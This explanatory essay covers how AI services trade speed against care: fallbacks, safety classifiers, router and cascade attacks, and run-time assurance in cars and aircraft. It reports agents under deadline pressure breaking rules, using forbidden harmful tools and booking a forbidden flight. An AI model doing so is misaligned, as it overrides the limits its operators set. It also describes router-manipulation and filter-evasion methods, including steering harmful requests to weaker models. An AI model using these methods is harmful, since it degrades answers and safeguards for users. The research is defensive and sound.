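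Until someone does this, there is a decent argument for making the default careful when errors are hard to spot. Users notice the delay when a setting is too slow and can lower it, but they may never learn that a setting is too fast and should be raised. This fits the request from Anthropic's customers to start from high effort and turn it down themselves. The argument is weaker for a free chatbot used mainly for trivial questions, where a slow default would waste a lot of time and some impatient people would leave for a faster but worse source. Anthropic has not settled on one answer, as the medium default of Claude Opus 5.5 shows.

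### Usage limits and full servers

Unlike a default, which applies from the start of a conversation, a fallback can change the model partway through, for reasons unrelated to the difficulty of the request. The main kinds of fallback differ in how much the user learns about the change and whether she can refuse it.

| Fallback | Trigger | What the user learns | Can the user refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
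| ChatGPT usage limit (mid-2026) | 160 messages in three hours on Plus and Go | The limit and the switch, from a help page | Only by waiting for the limit to reset |
| Retired ChatGPT model | OpenAI withdraws the model | Usually a notice weeks ahead | No, old chats continue on a newer model |
| DeepSeek's retired V4 Flash | DeepSeek releases V4.1 Flash | An entry in the change log | Not on DeepSeek's own service |
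| DeepSeek V4 Pro (plan dropped) | DeepSeek decides to phase the model out | Four days' notice | Customers objected and DeepSeek gave way |
| Claude safety check | A classifier flags the request | A notice, and a label on the answer | Yes, but the stronger model still won't answer |

Under the rule in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*, Plus and Go subscribers who had sent 160 messages within three hours moved to a mini version of the model until the limit reset. Free users had a limited allowance every five hours, and OpenAI could vary it with "system conditions" and other factors. A free user could therefore lose access to the better model sooner on a busy evening than on a quiet morning. Thinking mode had a separate limit, which few people can have reached. In August 2025, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*, users could send 3,000 messages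 a week before ChatGPT automatically switched them to a smaller thinking model.

A message limit applies regardless of what the next message is about. Someone with a complicated problem sends more messages than someone with a simple one, so the switch is more likely to come during hard work than easy work. If the woman with six medicines spends the evening working through them with ChatGPT, her question about kidney failure could go to the mini model.

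She could not have tested that model beforehand either. OpenAI introduced new mini fallbacks in April and July 2026 and left them out of the menu of models, saying they serve only as fallbacks. It reported that each was better than the mini model it replaced. Its notices did not include the comparison that matters to her, which is how much worse each was than the model the user had just lost.

Providers have other ways to handle a limit. In November 2025, OpenAI began offering users of Codex, its programming tool, a switch to a smaller model when they reached 90% of their allowance. A programmer could accept the switch for routine work and save the remaining 10% for something difficult. In September 2026, OpenAI stopped moving Plus and Pro subscribers to a mini voice model when they reached their daily limit.

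DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, charges twice as much at peak times as at other times. Its *Change Log* (2026) describes this as a way to encourage customers to schedule their work around the peaks. A business with a large batch of documents can wait until evening, a hospital with an urgent question can pay the higher price, and both get the model they asked for. This suits developers who pay by the token, but providers can't use prices to manage demand from free users, so they have to ration something else.

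In August 2026, OpenAI removed the limit on ordinary text for free users of ChatGPT and, in the same update, made the small GPT-5.6 Luna the default for the Free and Go plans. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ* promises unlimited everyday messages, subject to safeguards against abuse, and Engadget's *ChatGPT* (2026) adds that thinking has no separate limit unless the user is also working with files or other tools. Free users now start on a small model instead of dropping to one after a certain number of messages. This may still be an improvement, because a new small model can be better than an older large one, and users avoid a change of model in the middle of a conversation.

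### Retired models and DeepSeek's reversal

When a provider retires a model, it has to decide what happens to the conversations and software that still depend on it. When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it withdrew several older models from ChatGPT at once and reopened old conversations on the closest new equivalent. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about language models, noted that many people were very unhappy to lose GPT-4o. OpenAI later brought GPT-4o back for a time, and now generally keeps a model for 90 days after releasing a successor, though it gave only 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5.

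These switches don't necessarily make answers less careful. OpenAI moved chats that had used the reasoning model o3 to GPT-5 Thinking, and in June 2026 it moved chats from each GPT-5.2 model to the corresponding GPT-5.5 model. People who had chosen a slower model therefore still had one, and it was usually better than the old one.

On 10 September 2026, DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash, the smallest model in a new family. It announced that from 14 September it would send every request for its larger V4 Pro to V4.1 Flash, at the lower Flash price, until it released a V4.1 Pro. It gave no date for that release. DeepSeek (2026) justified the plan by saying that tests by multiple parties had put the new model ahead of V4 Pro on performance, cost, speed and total running time. TechNode's *DeepSeek formally launches V4.1 Flash, routes V4 Pro requests to Flash* (2026) and reports from other outlets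 described the plan as settled.

It never took effect, as DeepSeek announced that "in response to user demand" it would keep V4 Pro available after 14 September, with billing unchanged. Yotta Labs' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash Pricing* (2026), from a company that rents out computing power and sells access to DeepSeek's models, confirms that the reversal came before the deadline.

The customers had a reasonable case. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4.1 Flash solved 74.2% of the tasks on one programming benchmark, compared with 62.7% for V4 Pro. Without tools, it scored 36.8% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, compared with 42.7% for V4 Pro, and it was slightly behind on a test of graduate-level science. A software company would probably have got a better model for less money, but a service that answered specialist questions without looking anything up might have got a worse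 one. Neither could have predicted the effect on its own work from an average across benchmarks.

The AI Downside's *DeepSeek Is Retiring V4 Pro and Routing You to Flash* (2026), written before the reversal, collected objections that would have applied even to a better model. Some developers had tested their products on V4 Pro and did not want to start testing V4.1 Flash on live customers. One who ran education software explained that every new model follows safety instructions slightly differently, so each change requires another safety review, and four days is very little time for one. The article also credited DeepSeek with a large price cut and with keeping customers' software running instead of returning an error.

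An error would at least have forced developers to notice the change. Under DeepSeek's plan, software that requested V4 Pro by name would have kept receiving answers, and a developer who missed the email would have had little reason to suspect they came from a different model. DeepSeek did go ahead with a smaller change of this kind, and requests for the retired V4 Flash now temporarily go to V4.1 Flash under the old name. Because DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, customers who object can run the old model on rented machines, which users of a retired ChatGPT model can't do.

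Within weeks, an October update nearly closed the knowledge gap with V4 Pro, raising V4.1 Flash to 42.6% on Humanity's Last Exam at the same price. Customers who had kept V4 Pro could then compare the two models on their own questions and move when they were ready.

### Safety checks that switch models

Some fallbacks protect people outside the conversation. Anthropic's strongest public models could help an attacker write malicious software or develop a biological weapon, so the company runs automated safety classifiers on every request. When a classifier flags a request to Claude Fable 5 or 5.1, the system usually reruns it on a less capable model: Opus 5 for biology and Opus 4.8 for offensive cybersecurity, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 have narrower checks of the same kind, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude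 switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, and no model answers attempts to extract a model's internal reasoning.

The user sees a notice that the model has changed, and the answer shows which model wrote it. The conversation stays on the weaker model until she switches back. If she turns automatic switching off, a flagged request pauses the conversation, and she can reword the request or send it to the weaker model herself. She cannot insist on an answer from the stronger one. ChatGPT handled a similar switch much less clearly in 2025. Its router sent conversations showing acute distress to a reasoning model, and later to GPT-5 Instant once that performed as well, but ChatGPT told users which model was active only when they asked.

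The checks cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and saved memories, so text that the user didn't write can trigger one. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, the checks blocked almost all biology questions, and *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that the company knew this would frustrate legitimate users. An update in August reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85%, mainly by letting through questions on topics such as symptoms and laboratory results. Before then, someone who chose Fable 5 for a careful answer about her medicines could easily have got an answer from a weaker model.

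The rule for choosing between paths can account for this if L, the loss from a wrong decision, includes harm to strangers. A slightly worse answer about back pain harms one person a little on average, whereas help with a biological weapon could kill very many people. Anthropic could therefore justify many false alarms, and an individual user can't weigh that risk for herself. The argument is weaker for alarms unrelated to biology. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* describes a disease researcher whose session fell back to Opus 4.8 when his only message was "hello!"

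Anthropic originally planned to hide some interventions from users. When someone asked for help developing advanced language models, it would limit Fable 5's effectiveness without telling them or switching to another model, according to company documentation cited by Willison (2026). A researcher given this weakened help might have blamed the model or herself. Willison reports that after an outcry, Anthropic apologised and switched to a visible fallback for these requests.

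Visible safeguards are easier to work around, because an attacker can see which wording triggers them and try another. To keep them effective, Anthropic expected to flag more harmless requests for a while, according to its statement in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*. Some honest users would therefore get a weaker model more often, but all of them could know when it happened. That seems a good tradeoff for anyone relying on the answers, since people who know a weaker model has replied can check its work or go elsewhere.

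Developers who build on Claude get a different default. Unless they set up a fallback themselves, a flagged request returns no answer, only a stop reason that their software can read. A hospital would have to decide whether its patients should then see an error message or a weaker model's answer, and whether to tell them which model wrote it.

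## Crafted inputs and urgent instructions that change the mode

Text that the user did not write can trigger a safety check and can also change which path handles the user's request. A router or a cascade's scorer has to read a request to judge it, and much of that text may come from outsiders. For example, a hospital's chatbot takes in the patient's question, any leaflet she pastes in, and any web page the chatbot looks up.

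The router that chooses between models is usually small, because one that needed as much compute as the strong model would save nothing. Small classifiers often handle stray or garbled text poorly, though large language models cope with it fairly well.

Attackers may force requests onto the weak model to make somebody else's answers worse, or to get a harmful request to a model with poorer safeguards. They may force requests onto the strong model to run up the deployer's bill, or to get expensive answers at a low price. Enough requests on the slow path can also slow the service for everyone.

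### Forcing the strong model

Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025), in *Rerouting LLM Routers*, attacked the four RouteLLM routers, each set to send about half of ordinary requests to the strong model. They used a program to find short strings of text that raised a router's score, then put the same string in front of every test question. This moved 73% to 100% of the weak model's requests to the strong one, depending on the router and the test. The effective strings looked like gibberish, and telling the router that the question was hard did not work well.

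The large models mostly ignored the gibberish and answered the question. On school mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 44–50% to 63–67% because more of the problems reached the better model. If a service charges two cents a question because it expects to use the cheap model for most of them, an attacker could use the gibberish to get answers that would cost five cents elsewhere.

Those results apply to an attacker who knows the router's internals. Strings that the researchers built for one router and used on another redirected between 16% and 82% of the weak model's requests on a multiple-choice test. The researchers also tried their 40 strings on commercial routers in 2024, and the results varied widely.

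| Router | Ordinary requests sent to the strong model | Effect of the added text | Effect on cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unify | 49% | Moved 79% to 91% of the rest | About 1.7 times as high |
| NotDiamond | 82% | Moved 15% to 21% of the rest | Not measured |
| OpenRouter | 4% | Nine strings moved every request, the others none | Over eight times as high when all moved |

The companies may well have changed these routers since then. NotDiamond's looked the most robust, but it already sent most requests to the expensive model, so crafted inputs could add less to the cost.

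### Forcing the weak model

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RerouteGuard*, tested attacks that push requests to the strong model and attacks that push them to the weak one. They used the same four routers, with GPT-4o as the strong model and the older Mixtral as the weak one. On school mathematics problems, an attacker who could see the router's scores moved 86% to 99% of the weak model's requests to the strong model. Attacks in the other direction succeeded 10% to 95% of the time. Added text tends to make a request look more complicated, so some attempts to push requests to the weak model sent more of them to the strong one.

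The attack did not always work, but on the worst-affected router it cut the share of right answers from 38% to 15%. The researchers also sent 250 harmful requests through that router. On its own, Mixtral gave harmful answers to 76% of them and GPT-4o to about 10%. Forcing requests to Mixtral, the weaker model, raised the system's share of harmful answers from 43% to 73%.

Such an attack can use plain language instead of gibberish. Zhang and colleagues cite a news report that asking for a quick reply could make GPT-5's router send a harmful question to a less secure model. An honest user in a hurry might write the same words, so a filter couldn't safely treat them as proof of an attack.

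To degrade someone else's answers, the attacker also has to get text into that person's request. Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker intercepts the request, but anyone who can do that could change the question instead. A more likely route is a document or web page that the system reads along with the question. Both studies put the text directly in front of the question, so they don't show how well it would work from inside a long document.

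### Why a cascade can be weaker than its strongest model

To make a cascade return a wrong answer from its cheap model, an attacker has to get the model to make a mistake and the scorer to accept it. In *When Efficiency Backfires*, Sun and colleagues searched for text that did both, across 33 cascade configurations and nine datasets. In one cascade whose parts they could inspect, the text cut accuracy from 78% to 21%. The same text cut the strong model's accuracy only from 76% to 63% when that model worked alone.

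The strong model answers the escalated requests in either case, so the difference comes entirely from the requests that the cascade keeps on the fast path:

e_cascade − e_slow = a × (f − s).

Here a is the share of requests that the cascade answers on the fast path, and f and s are the error rates of the fast and slow models on those requests. In the invented example of 1,000 requests, the strict threshold keeps 700 on the fast path. The fast model gets 40 of them wrong and the slow model would get 10 wrong, so the cascade makes 30 more mistakes than the slow model alone. If crafted text makes the cascade keep 900 requests, of which the fast model gets 400 wrong and the slow model would get 90 wrong, the difference grows to 310.

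Sun and colleagues argue that this weakness exists even without an attack, because the later model is normally at least as accurate on the requests the cheap model keeps. But in one of their own results, the cascade scored 78% before the attack and its strong model 76%, so the cheap model must have done better on the requests it kept. A cascade can beat its strongest model on ordinary requests and still do much worse under attack.

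In the worst cases, the attacks in the study cut accuracy by 84.6%, raised token cost by 148.9% and increased running time by 108.9%. The fall in accuracy is relative, so a cascade that was right 80% of the time would drop to about 12%. All three figures assume an attacker who can inspect the system. One attack lowers accuracy by keeping wrong answers on the fast path, while a different attack raises token cost and running time by pushing requests onto the slow path.

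When the researchers reused their text on cascades of models that they could reach only through an API, accuracy fell by 17% to 21%. In one cascade, it fell from 93.5% to 76%. The cascades also stopped early more often, which cut the cost of answering by 15% to 45%, so a deployer who monitored only cost would have mistaken the attack for an improvement.

### Slowing the service for everyone

The attacked requests took about twice as long to run, an increase of 108.9%. Sun and colleagues warn that many such requests could use up shared computing power and slow the service for other users, although they measured the running time of the attacked requests rather than delays in a real queue.

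Suppose 1,000 requests arrive every minute, 300 of them need the slow path, and the slow servers can handle 350 a minute. An attacker adds 100 requests a minute that all escalate to the slow path, which brings its load to 400. The backlog grows by 50 a minute. After an hour, 3,000 requests are waiting, and a new one on the slow path waits more than eight minutes.

Full servers can also trigger a fallback to a smaller model. An attacker who fills them could therefore force the weaker model on thousands of people without altering their requests.

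### Filters and their mistakes

A filter can check for strange text before a request reaches the router. Shafran and colleagues tested one that used a small language model to measure how improbable each request's text was. Against one string, the filter caught 97% of the altered requests and wrongly flagged 3% of the normal ones. They then changed their search for strings to favor natural-looking text, and the same filter at the same setting caught none of the altered requests. The new strings still diverted between 51% and 100% of the requests that would otherwise have gone to the weak model, depending on the router and the test.

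Sun and colleagues had only partial success with three simple filters. Their attack had cut a cascade's accuracy on a set of news headlines from 78% to 23%, and the filters raised it to between 42% and 50%. At its strictest setting, one filter stopped about 79% of attacks but interfered with 46% of harmless requests.

Zhang and colleagues' filter, RerouteGuard, did much better. This small model compares each new request with four normal ones and blocks it if most comparisons suggest an attack, which takes about nine milliseconds. It detected more than 99% of the known kinds of attack and wrongly flagged fewer than 2.5% of normal requests. Attackers who could inspect the filter and adapt to it still succeeded 26% to 32% of the time, while those who could see only its scores failed every time.

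When attacks are rare, even a filter with a low false-alarm rate can flag far more legitimate requests than attacks. Suppose one request in 10,000 is an attack and the filter wrongly flags 2% of the others. Among a million requests, it would catch about 100 attacks and flag about 20,000 legitimate requests. Blocking every flagged request would do a lot of harm, and sending them all to the weak model would help anyone trying to make the system use that model. A hospital would do better to give flagged questions about medicines a slow answer and limit how many slow answers each person can get.

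### When somebody tells an agent to hurry

An agent may take less care when a manager says a client is waiting, even though the manager isn't attacking it. This is partly because the agent has less time. *Executable but Unfaithful* (2026) gave coding agents different time limits for writing software tests. With 60 seconds, only 10.5% of their Java tests and 5.5% of their Python tests ran successfully, though a test that won't run is at least easy to notice. Both shares rose sharply with more time because the agents could check and repair their work.

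It is harder to notice when an agent breaks a rule to finish on time. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gave agents simulated jobs in cybersecurity, biology and other risky fields. Each agent had a safe tool, which always returned an error, and a harmful one that its instructions clearly forbade. The agent then received up to twelve increasingly insistent messages applying one kind of pressure, such as time, money or a shortage of resources. In the time version, the deadline shrank from more than six months to less than an hour, and the senders rose from automated systems to senior executives.

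Under the full series of pressure messages, the models used the harmful tool in an average of 46.9% of scenarios, with Gemini 2.5 Pro highest at 79%. Without any pressure messages, most models seldom used it, and OpenAI's o3 did so in about 2% of scenarios. When asked directly, the models called the harmful tools unsafe more than 99% of the time.

The 46.9% figure covers six kinds of pressure, so it doesn't isolate the effect of deadlines. Agents under pressure also had up to 156 turns to give in, compared with 12 for agents not under pressure, so some of the increase may come from repeated failure with a tool that could never work.

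Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, measured the share of applicable rules that agents followed in travel planning, web tasks and other work. As pressure rose from low to high, that share fell from 71% to 55% for GPT-4o and from 69% to 47% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-4o's rate of reaching its goal rose from 61% to 69% of tasks, since breaking a rule can remove an obstacle. The high-pressure tasks set the goal against the rules, so these figures combine the effects of urgency and a harder situation.

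One of their cases separates the two better. An agent had to get a traveller to Tokyo by nine in the morning without flying. It found that the fastest train would arrive five hours late and decided to book a flight as an exception because of the urgency. When the instructions did not stress urgency, the agent ran into the same problem but refused, explaining that no permitted route was available. This is a single case, and all the models named here from the two studies are more than a year old, but it would be unwise to assume that newer agents are immune without repeating the tests.

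The person giving the deadline may not catch the mistake either, because the same deadline can make both the agent and its supervisor less careful. *Quick Build, Careful Check?* (2026) found that people at hackathons, where teams build software in a short time, gave up their usual checks when time ran short. Some who preferred to review AI-written work in small pieces accepted larger pieces with less scrutiny.

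Asking the agent to review its own plan did not help in Jiang and Tang's tests. With the review, GPT-4o followed 53% of the rules under high pressure, slightly fewer than without it. Keeping urgent messages and failed attempts away from the planning component worked better, but raised the share of rules followed only from 47% to 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 55% to 56% for GPT-4o. A booking tool that blocked flight purchases would have stopped the Tokyo booking however urgent the message was, much as separate systems enforce limits in cars and aircraft.

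### Letting outside text raise the level of care

The choice of mode should be easier to protect than an agent's judgement, because engineers can decide what information is allowed to set the mode. A hospital knows which page of its website a question came from, which department is using the system and which tool an agent is about to call. An outsider can't change any of these by rewording a document. The hospital could set the mode using only this trusted information, for example by sending every question from its medicines page to the slow path. ChatGPT has moved in this direction for Plus and Pro subscribers, whose written requests no longer change the thinking level.

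The disadvantage is that the text may contain the best reason for taking care. The woman on warfarin mentions her failing kidneys in her question and nowhere else. A better rule is to let untrusted text raise the level of care but never lower it:

level used = the higher of (level set by trusted information, level suggested by the text).

The trusted level is then the minimum level of care for that kind of task. If the medicines page sets it at medium, a mention of kidney failure can raise it to high. A request in a pasted leaflet for a quick answer has no effect.

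The rule guarantees users only the floor. If the floor is the fast path, an attack still works when crafted text gets the scorer to accept a wrong answer, because the text keeps the level from rising without lowering it. To prevent this, a hospital has to set the floor for serious questions at the slow path and give up the savings on those questions.

The rule can also slow down someone with a good reason to hurry. A nurse whose patient is having a seizure may type that she needs the answer now, and the system would ignore the request. The hospital would have to foresee this and give the emergency department a fast setting or a button that staff can press. A button is safer than a typed request because a pasted document can contain such a request but can't press a button, although an AI agent that controls the screen might.

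### Spending caps

Under this rule, anyone can make the system spend more, so attacks that run up costs become easier. Combining several routers is unlikely to help. Zhang and colleagues let four routers decide by majority vote, and at least 99% of attempts to force the use of the strong model still succeeded. The deployer therefore needs to set a spending limit and decide what happens when the system reaches it.

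Suppose a hospital allows $30 a day for slow answers at three cents each, which pays for 1,000 of them. An attacker could use them all early in the morning. If the system then sends everyone to the fast path, the attacker has lowered the level of care for every patient for the rest of the day, which the rule was supposed to prevent.

Separate caps for each user limit the damage. If each person gets 20 slow answers, the attacker would need 50 accounts to use up the budget. Shafran and colleagues also suggest watching for users whose requests reach the strong model unusually often and adjusting the threshold for each of them. They point out that such a user may have difficult questions, that the system knows little about new users, and that an attacker can keep opening accounts. A hospital that ties each account to a patient record can prevent most of these extra accounts, but a free chatbot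 that anyone can join has much less protection.

When someone reaches her cap, a fast answer about a film is fine. If her question has a floor, the system could put it in a queue, pass it to a pharmacist, or tell her that it can't give a careful answer until tomorrow. These options all have drawbacks, and an attacker could waste the pharmacist's time. But a fast answer without a warning would be worse, because she couldn't tell that it had received less care. The hospital could also reserve $20 of the $30 for registered patients with questions about medicines, so that anonymous requests could use up only the other $10.

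## Cars and aircraft: limits enforced by a separate system

A patient is usually no worse off if a chatbot takes another ten seconds to answer, but a car doing 45 mph travels about 200 metres in that time, whether or not its software has identified what is ahead. As a fatal crash in 2018 showed, engineers who build cars and aircraft can't treat delay as the safe choice, so many of them use a separate, simpler system to enforce limits on the main one.

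### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental self-driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator in the driver's seat was supposed to take over if needed. The investigation report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

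| Seconds before impact | Software's label for Herzberg | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown object, changing several times | Standing still or driving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still, then riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around it |
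| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; emergency, and a one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | The delay ends; an alarm sounds and the car starts to slow gently |
| 0.02 | | The operator takes the wheel at 39 mph |

The software had more than five seconds' warning, but it discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it reclassified the object, so it never detected that the pedestrian was steadily crossing the road. Its design also didn't account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them and its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times.

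Uber's self-driving division had chosen the one-second delay, which it called action suppression. The delay applied whenever avoiding a crash would take braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, about three-quarters of what the car could manage on that road. During that second, the software checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another route. Uber told investigators it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. This was a reasonable worry. Another vehicle had rear-ended the test car in 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's self-driving cars, though careless drivers could account for many of those.

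After the delay, the software braked up to its limit only if that could prevent the crash altogether. If the emergency was too severe for that, it sounded an alarm and slowed the car only gently.

Uber knew about the one-second delay and relied on the operator to act during it, but the car did not alert her when it began. No public authority had to approve this arrangement. Arizona did not require companies to apply before running such tests, and federal safety reports were voluntary.

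The Volvo also had its own automatic braking, which could detect pedestrians, but that system was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no rule for which system took priority if both sent commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements with its system working. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but tests on a British track with a real car and a dummy pushing a bicycle gave similar results. After the crash, Uber solved both problems and kept Volvo's braking on. Uber also phased out the delay and reported no increase in false alarms, although it was then testing at no more than 25 mph.

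The board named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. She had been streaming a television show on her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators as contributing factors.

### How much the delay mattered

Cooper and colleagues use the crash as an example of the trade-off between accuracy and speed, and conclude that the car was "neither accurate nor efficient". They count more than six seconds of indecision, slightly more than the 5.6 seconds the board reported. They also write that the sensors agreed she was a pedestrian only after the car had hit her, whereas the board found that the software never identified her as one. They see the outcome as a sign of poor design rather than a well-reasoned choice between accuracy and speed. That explanation fits the changing labels better than it fits the one-second delay, which Uber had deliberately chosen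 to avoid false alarms.

The delay probably made less difference than the indecision before it. Based on the speeds in the board's table, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the delay began. Uber's software limited how suddenly the car could brake. If the car had started braking immediately within those limits, it would still have hit her at roughly 30 to 35 mph instead of 39. With the more sudden braking that Uber allowed after the crash, it would have hit her at a little over 20 mph. These are rough estimates, and a slower car would also have given her more time to get clear.

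Braking earlier would have helped much more. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 74 metres away, and braking at less than 40% of the software's limit would have stopped it in time. Cooper and colleagues point out that there were no other cars on the road, so slowing down to resolve the uncertainty would have been safe. Waiting for certainty was dangerous here because the car kept going at full speed while it waited. A system can sometimes lower c, the loss from delay in the basic rule, by acting cautiously while it waits.

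Cooper and colleagues doubt that even an attentive operator could have reacted in time, because people need an average of 17 seconds to take over from an automated car. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and respond, and concluded that this would probably have been enough. The board's view seems more convincing, because the operator was trained and had been told to keep her hands over the wheel and a foot over the brake. But the board warned that people are very poor at monitoring automation, and that they miss more failures when failures are rare. About five months before the crash, Uber had gone from two operators per car to one.

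### A simple system that can overrule a complex one

Two years earlier, in May 2016, an automatic safeguard saved a student pilot who had passed out during a hard turn in an American F-16. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. A collision-avoidance system then rolled the wings level and pulled the nose up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

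This is an example of run-time assurance, in which a system checks and corrects another controller's commands during operation. That controller may be a human pilot or software too complicated to verify. Testing alone can't show that such software is safe enough for a passenger aircraft, because a failure that threatens safety must be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. One aircraft flying nonstop would take more than 100,000 years to fly a billion hours.

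The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed in the 1990s so that engineers could try new control software without endangering the machine it ran on. In normal operation, a complex controller proposes each command. A simple monitor predicts what would happen if the machine carried it out for one short interval. If a backup controller could still recover afterwards, the monitor lets the command through unchanged. If not, the backup takes over, and it can hand control back once the machine is safe.

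ASTM International, which publishes technical standards, built on this idea in F3269, its standard for run-time assurance. It published the first version for drones in 2017 and a broader one for aircraft in 2021. The standard describes how a developer can use monitors and backups to keep a complex function within safe limits when normal certification methods don't suit the function.

The monitor's decision depends on a safe region, and not being in an accident at the moment isn't enough to be inside it. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 mph. It hasn't hit anything, but it can't avoid doing so. A state is in the safe region only if the backup can keep the machine inside that region from then on:

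if x(t₀) is in the safe region, then x(t) is in the safe region at every later time t.

Here x(t) is the state of the machine at time t, such as its speed and position. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the switching condition, which in words is:

command used = the main controller's command, if the predicted next state is in the safe region; otherwise, the backup's command.

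The monitor can apply this condition without knowing how the main controller decided what to do. Engineers can therefore replace that controller, even with a neural network, and keep the same verified monitor and backup. Hobbs and colleagues warn that the guarantee fails if the real machine differs significantly from the model used to predict its movements. They add that developers still need some confidence in the main controller.

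### A braking example

Suppose a car is approaching a stationary obstacle and its backup is to brake in a straight line. Let v be its speed, t_r the time before the brakes act, and a the deceleration. The distance it needs is

d_stop = v × t_r + v² / (2a),

and the car is in its safe region while the distance to the obstacle is at least d_stop. The table assumes that the backup takes half a second to act and slows the car by 7 metres per second squared.

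| Speed | Travelled before braking | Travelled while braking | Distance needed | With one more second of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s (22 mph) | 5 m | 7.1 m | 12.1 m | 22.1 m |
| 20 m/s (45 mph) | 10 m | 28.6 m | 38.6 m | 58.6 m |
| 30 m/s (67 mph) | 15 m | 64.3 m | 79.3 m | 109.3 m |

If the monitor checks ten times a second, a car doing 20 metres a second moves 2 metres between checks. If the obstacle is 41 metres away, the car will still have 39 metres at the next check, so the main controller can continue. If the obstacle is 39 metres away, the car would have only 37 metres by the next check, so the backup has to brake now.

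A delay to rule out false alarms can be safe if the monitor includes it in the response time, t_r. For a car travelling at 20 metres a second with a one-second delay and no other lag, the stopping distance, d_stop, is 48.6 metres. By that measure, Uber's car left its safe region about two and a half seconds before impact, more than a second before its software identified an emergency.

A monitor that used the same software's predictions would have missed this too, because at that moment the software classified Herzberg as a bicycle travelling along the next lane and predicted no obstacle ahead. A monitor needs its own way of detecting danger. Volvo's system had one, and in the simulation it warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact.

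A more cautious monitor also intervenes more often when it doesn't need to. If it treated every pedestrian near the kerb as an obstacle, the car would brake constantly on a busy street. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that a safe region with a simple fixed shape takes little computation to check but can exclude many states from which the backup could recover. The backup then takes over more often than it needs to. Uber built in its delay because it feared false alarms, and a designer who draws the safe region has to weigh the same risk.

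### Deadlines that change with the road

A monitor intervenes near the edge of the safe region, but a car can also avoid getting near that edge by adjusting how long its software spends on each decision. *D3* (Gog, Kalra and colleagues, 2022) describes driving software that sets its own computing deadlines based on the car's speed and surroundings. The software divides the total time among tasks such as detecting objects and planning a path, and for detection it picks the most accurate method that normally finishes in time. If a task is late, the software quickly produces a rougher result, for example by adjusting the previous plan to the car's new position. After several missed deadlines, it can brake or pull over.

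A comparison of two versions of an object detector shows why no fixed setting works. The slower, more accurate version detected a pedestrian 72 metres away, and the faster one only at 40 metres. At 7 metres a second, the car needed 7.66 metres to stop with the fast detector and 11.14 with the slow one, so if someone stepped out 9 metres ahead, only the fast one would prevent a crash. At 17 metres a second, the car needed 43.43 metres to stop with the fast detector, more than its 40-metre detection range. The slow detector was safer at this speed because it detected the pedestrian much earlier. A high driving speed alone therefore doesn't justify less computation.

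The researchers tested the system on 50 kilometres of deliberately difficult simulated driving. The car had 25 collisions with deadlines that adapted to the situation, compared with 78 when its components ran at fixed intervals based on their worst-case running times, and the researchers emphasise this 68% reduction. A fairer comparison is with the best fixed deadline, which resulted in 34 collisions, and some of that difference of nine could be chance.

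Two of the test scenes needed opposite settings. In one, a person stepped out from behind a truck and the car had to swerve. At 12 metres a second, the car avoided a collision with a deadline of 200 milliseconds. It crashed with longer deadlines, but also with the shortest, 125 milliseconds, because the quick detector detected the person only 12 metres away instead of 20. In the other scene, the car approached a traffic jam with a partly hidden motorcycle, and slower, more accurate settings worked better. With adaptive deadlines, the car avoided a crash in both scenes except at the highest speed tested in each.

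Designers can also use spare time to save energy. *Energy-Efficient Adaptive System Reconfiguration for Dynamic Deadlines in Autonomous Driving* (2021) varies the deadline with the car's speed, as D3 does, but it slows the processor when there is time to spare, while D3 uses that time to produce a more accurate result. Both systems meet their deadlines, so a passenger who knew only that couldn't tell which one the car was using.

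Test results for a single component are weak evidence of whether the whole car is safer. *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that researchers have tested many adjustable object detectors on how well they perceive the scene, not on how the car then drives. Similarly, a language model's exam score at low effort does not measure what people do with its answers.

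### What carries over to language models

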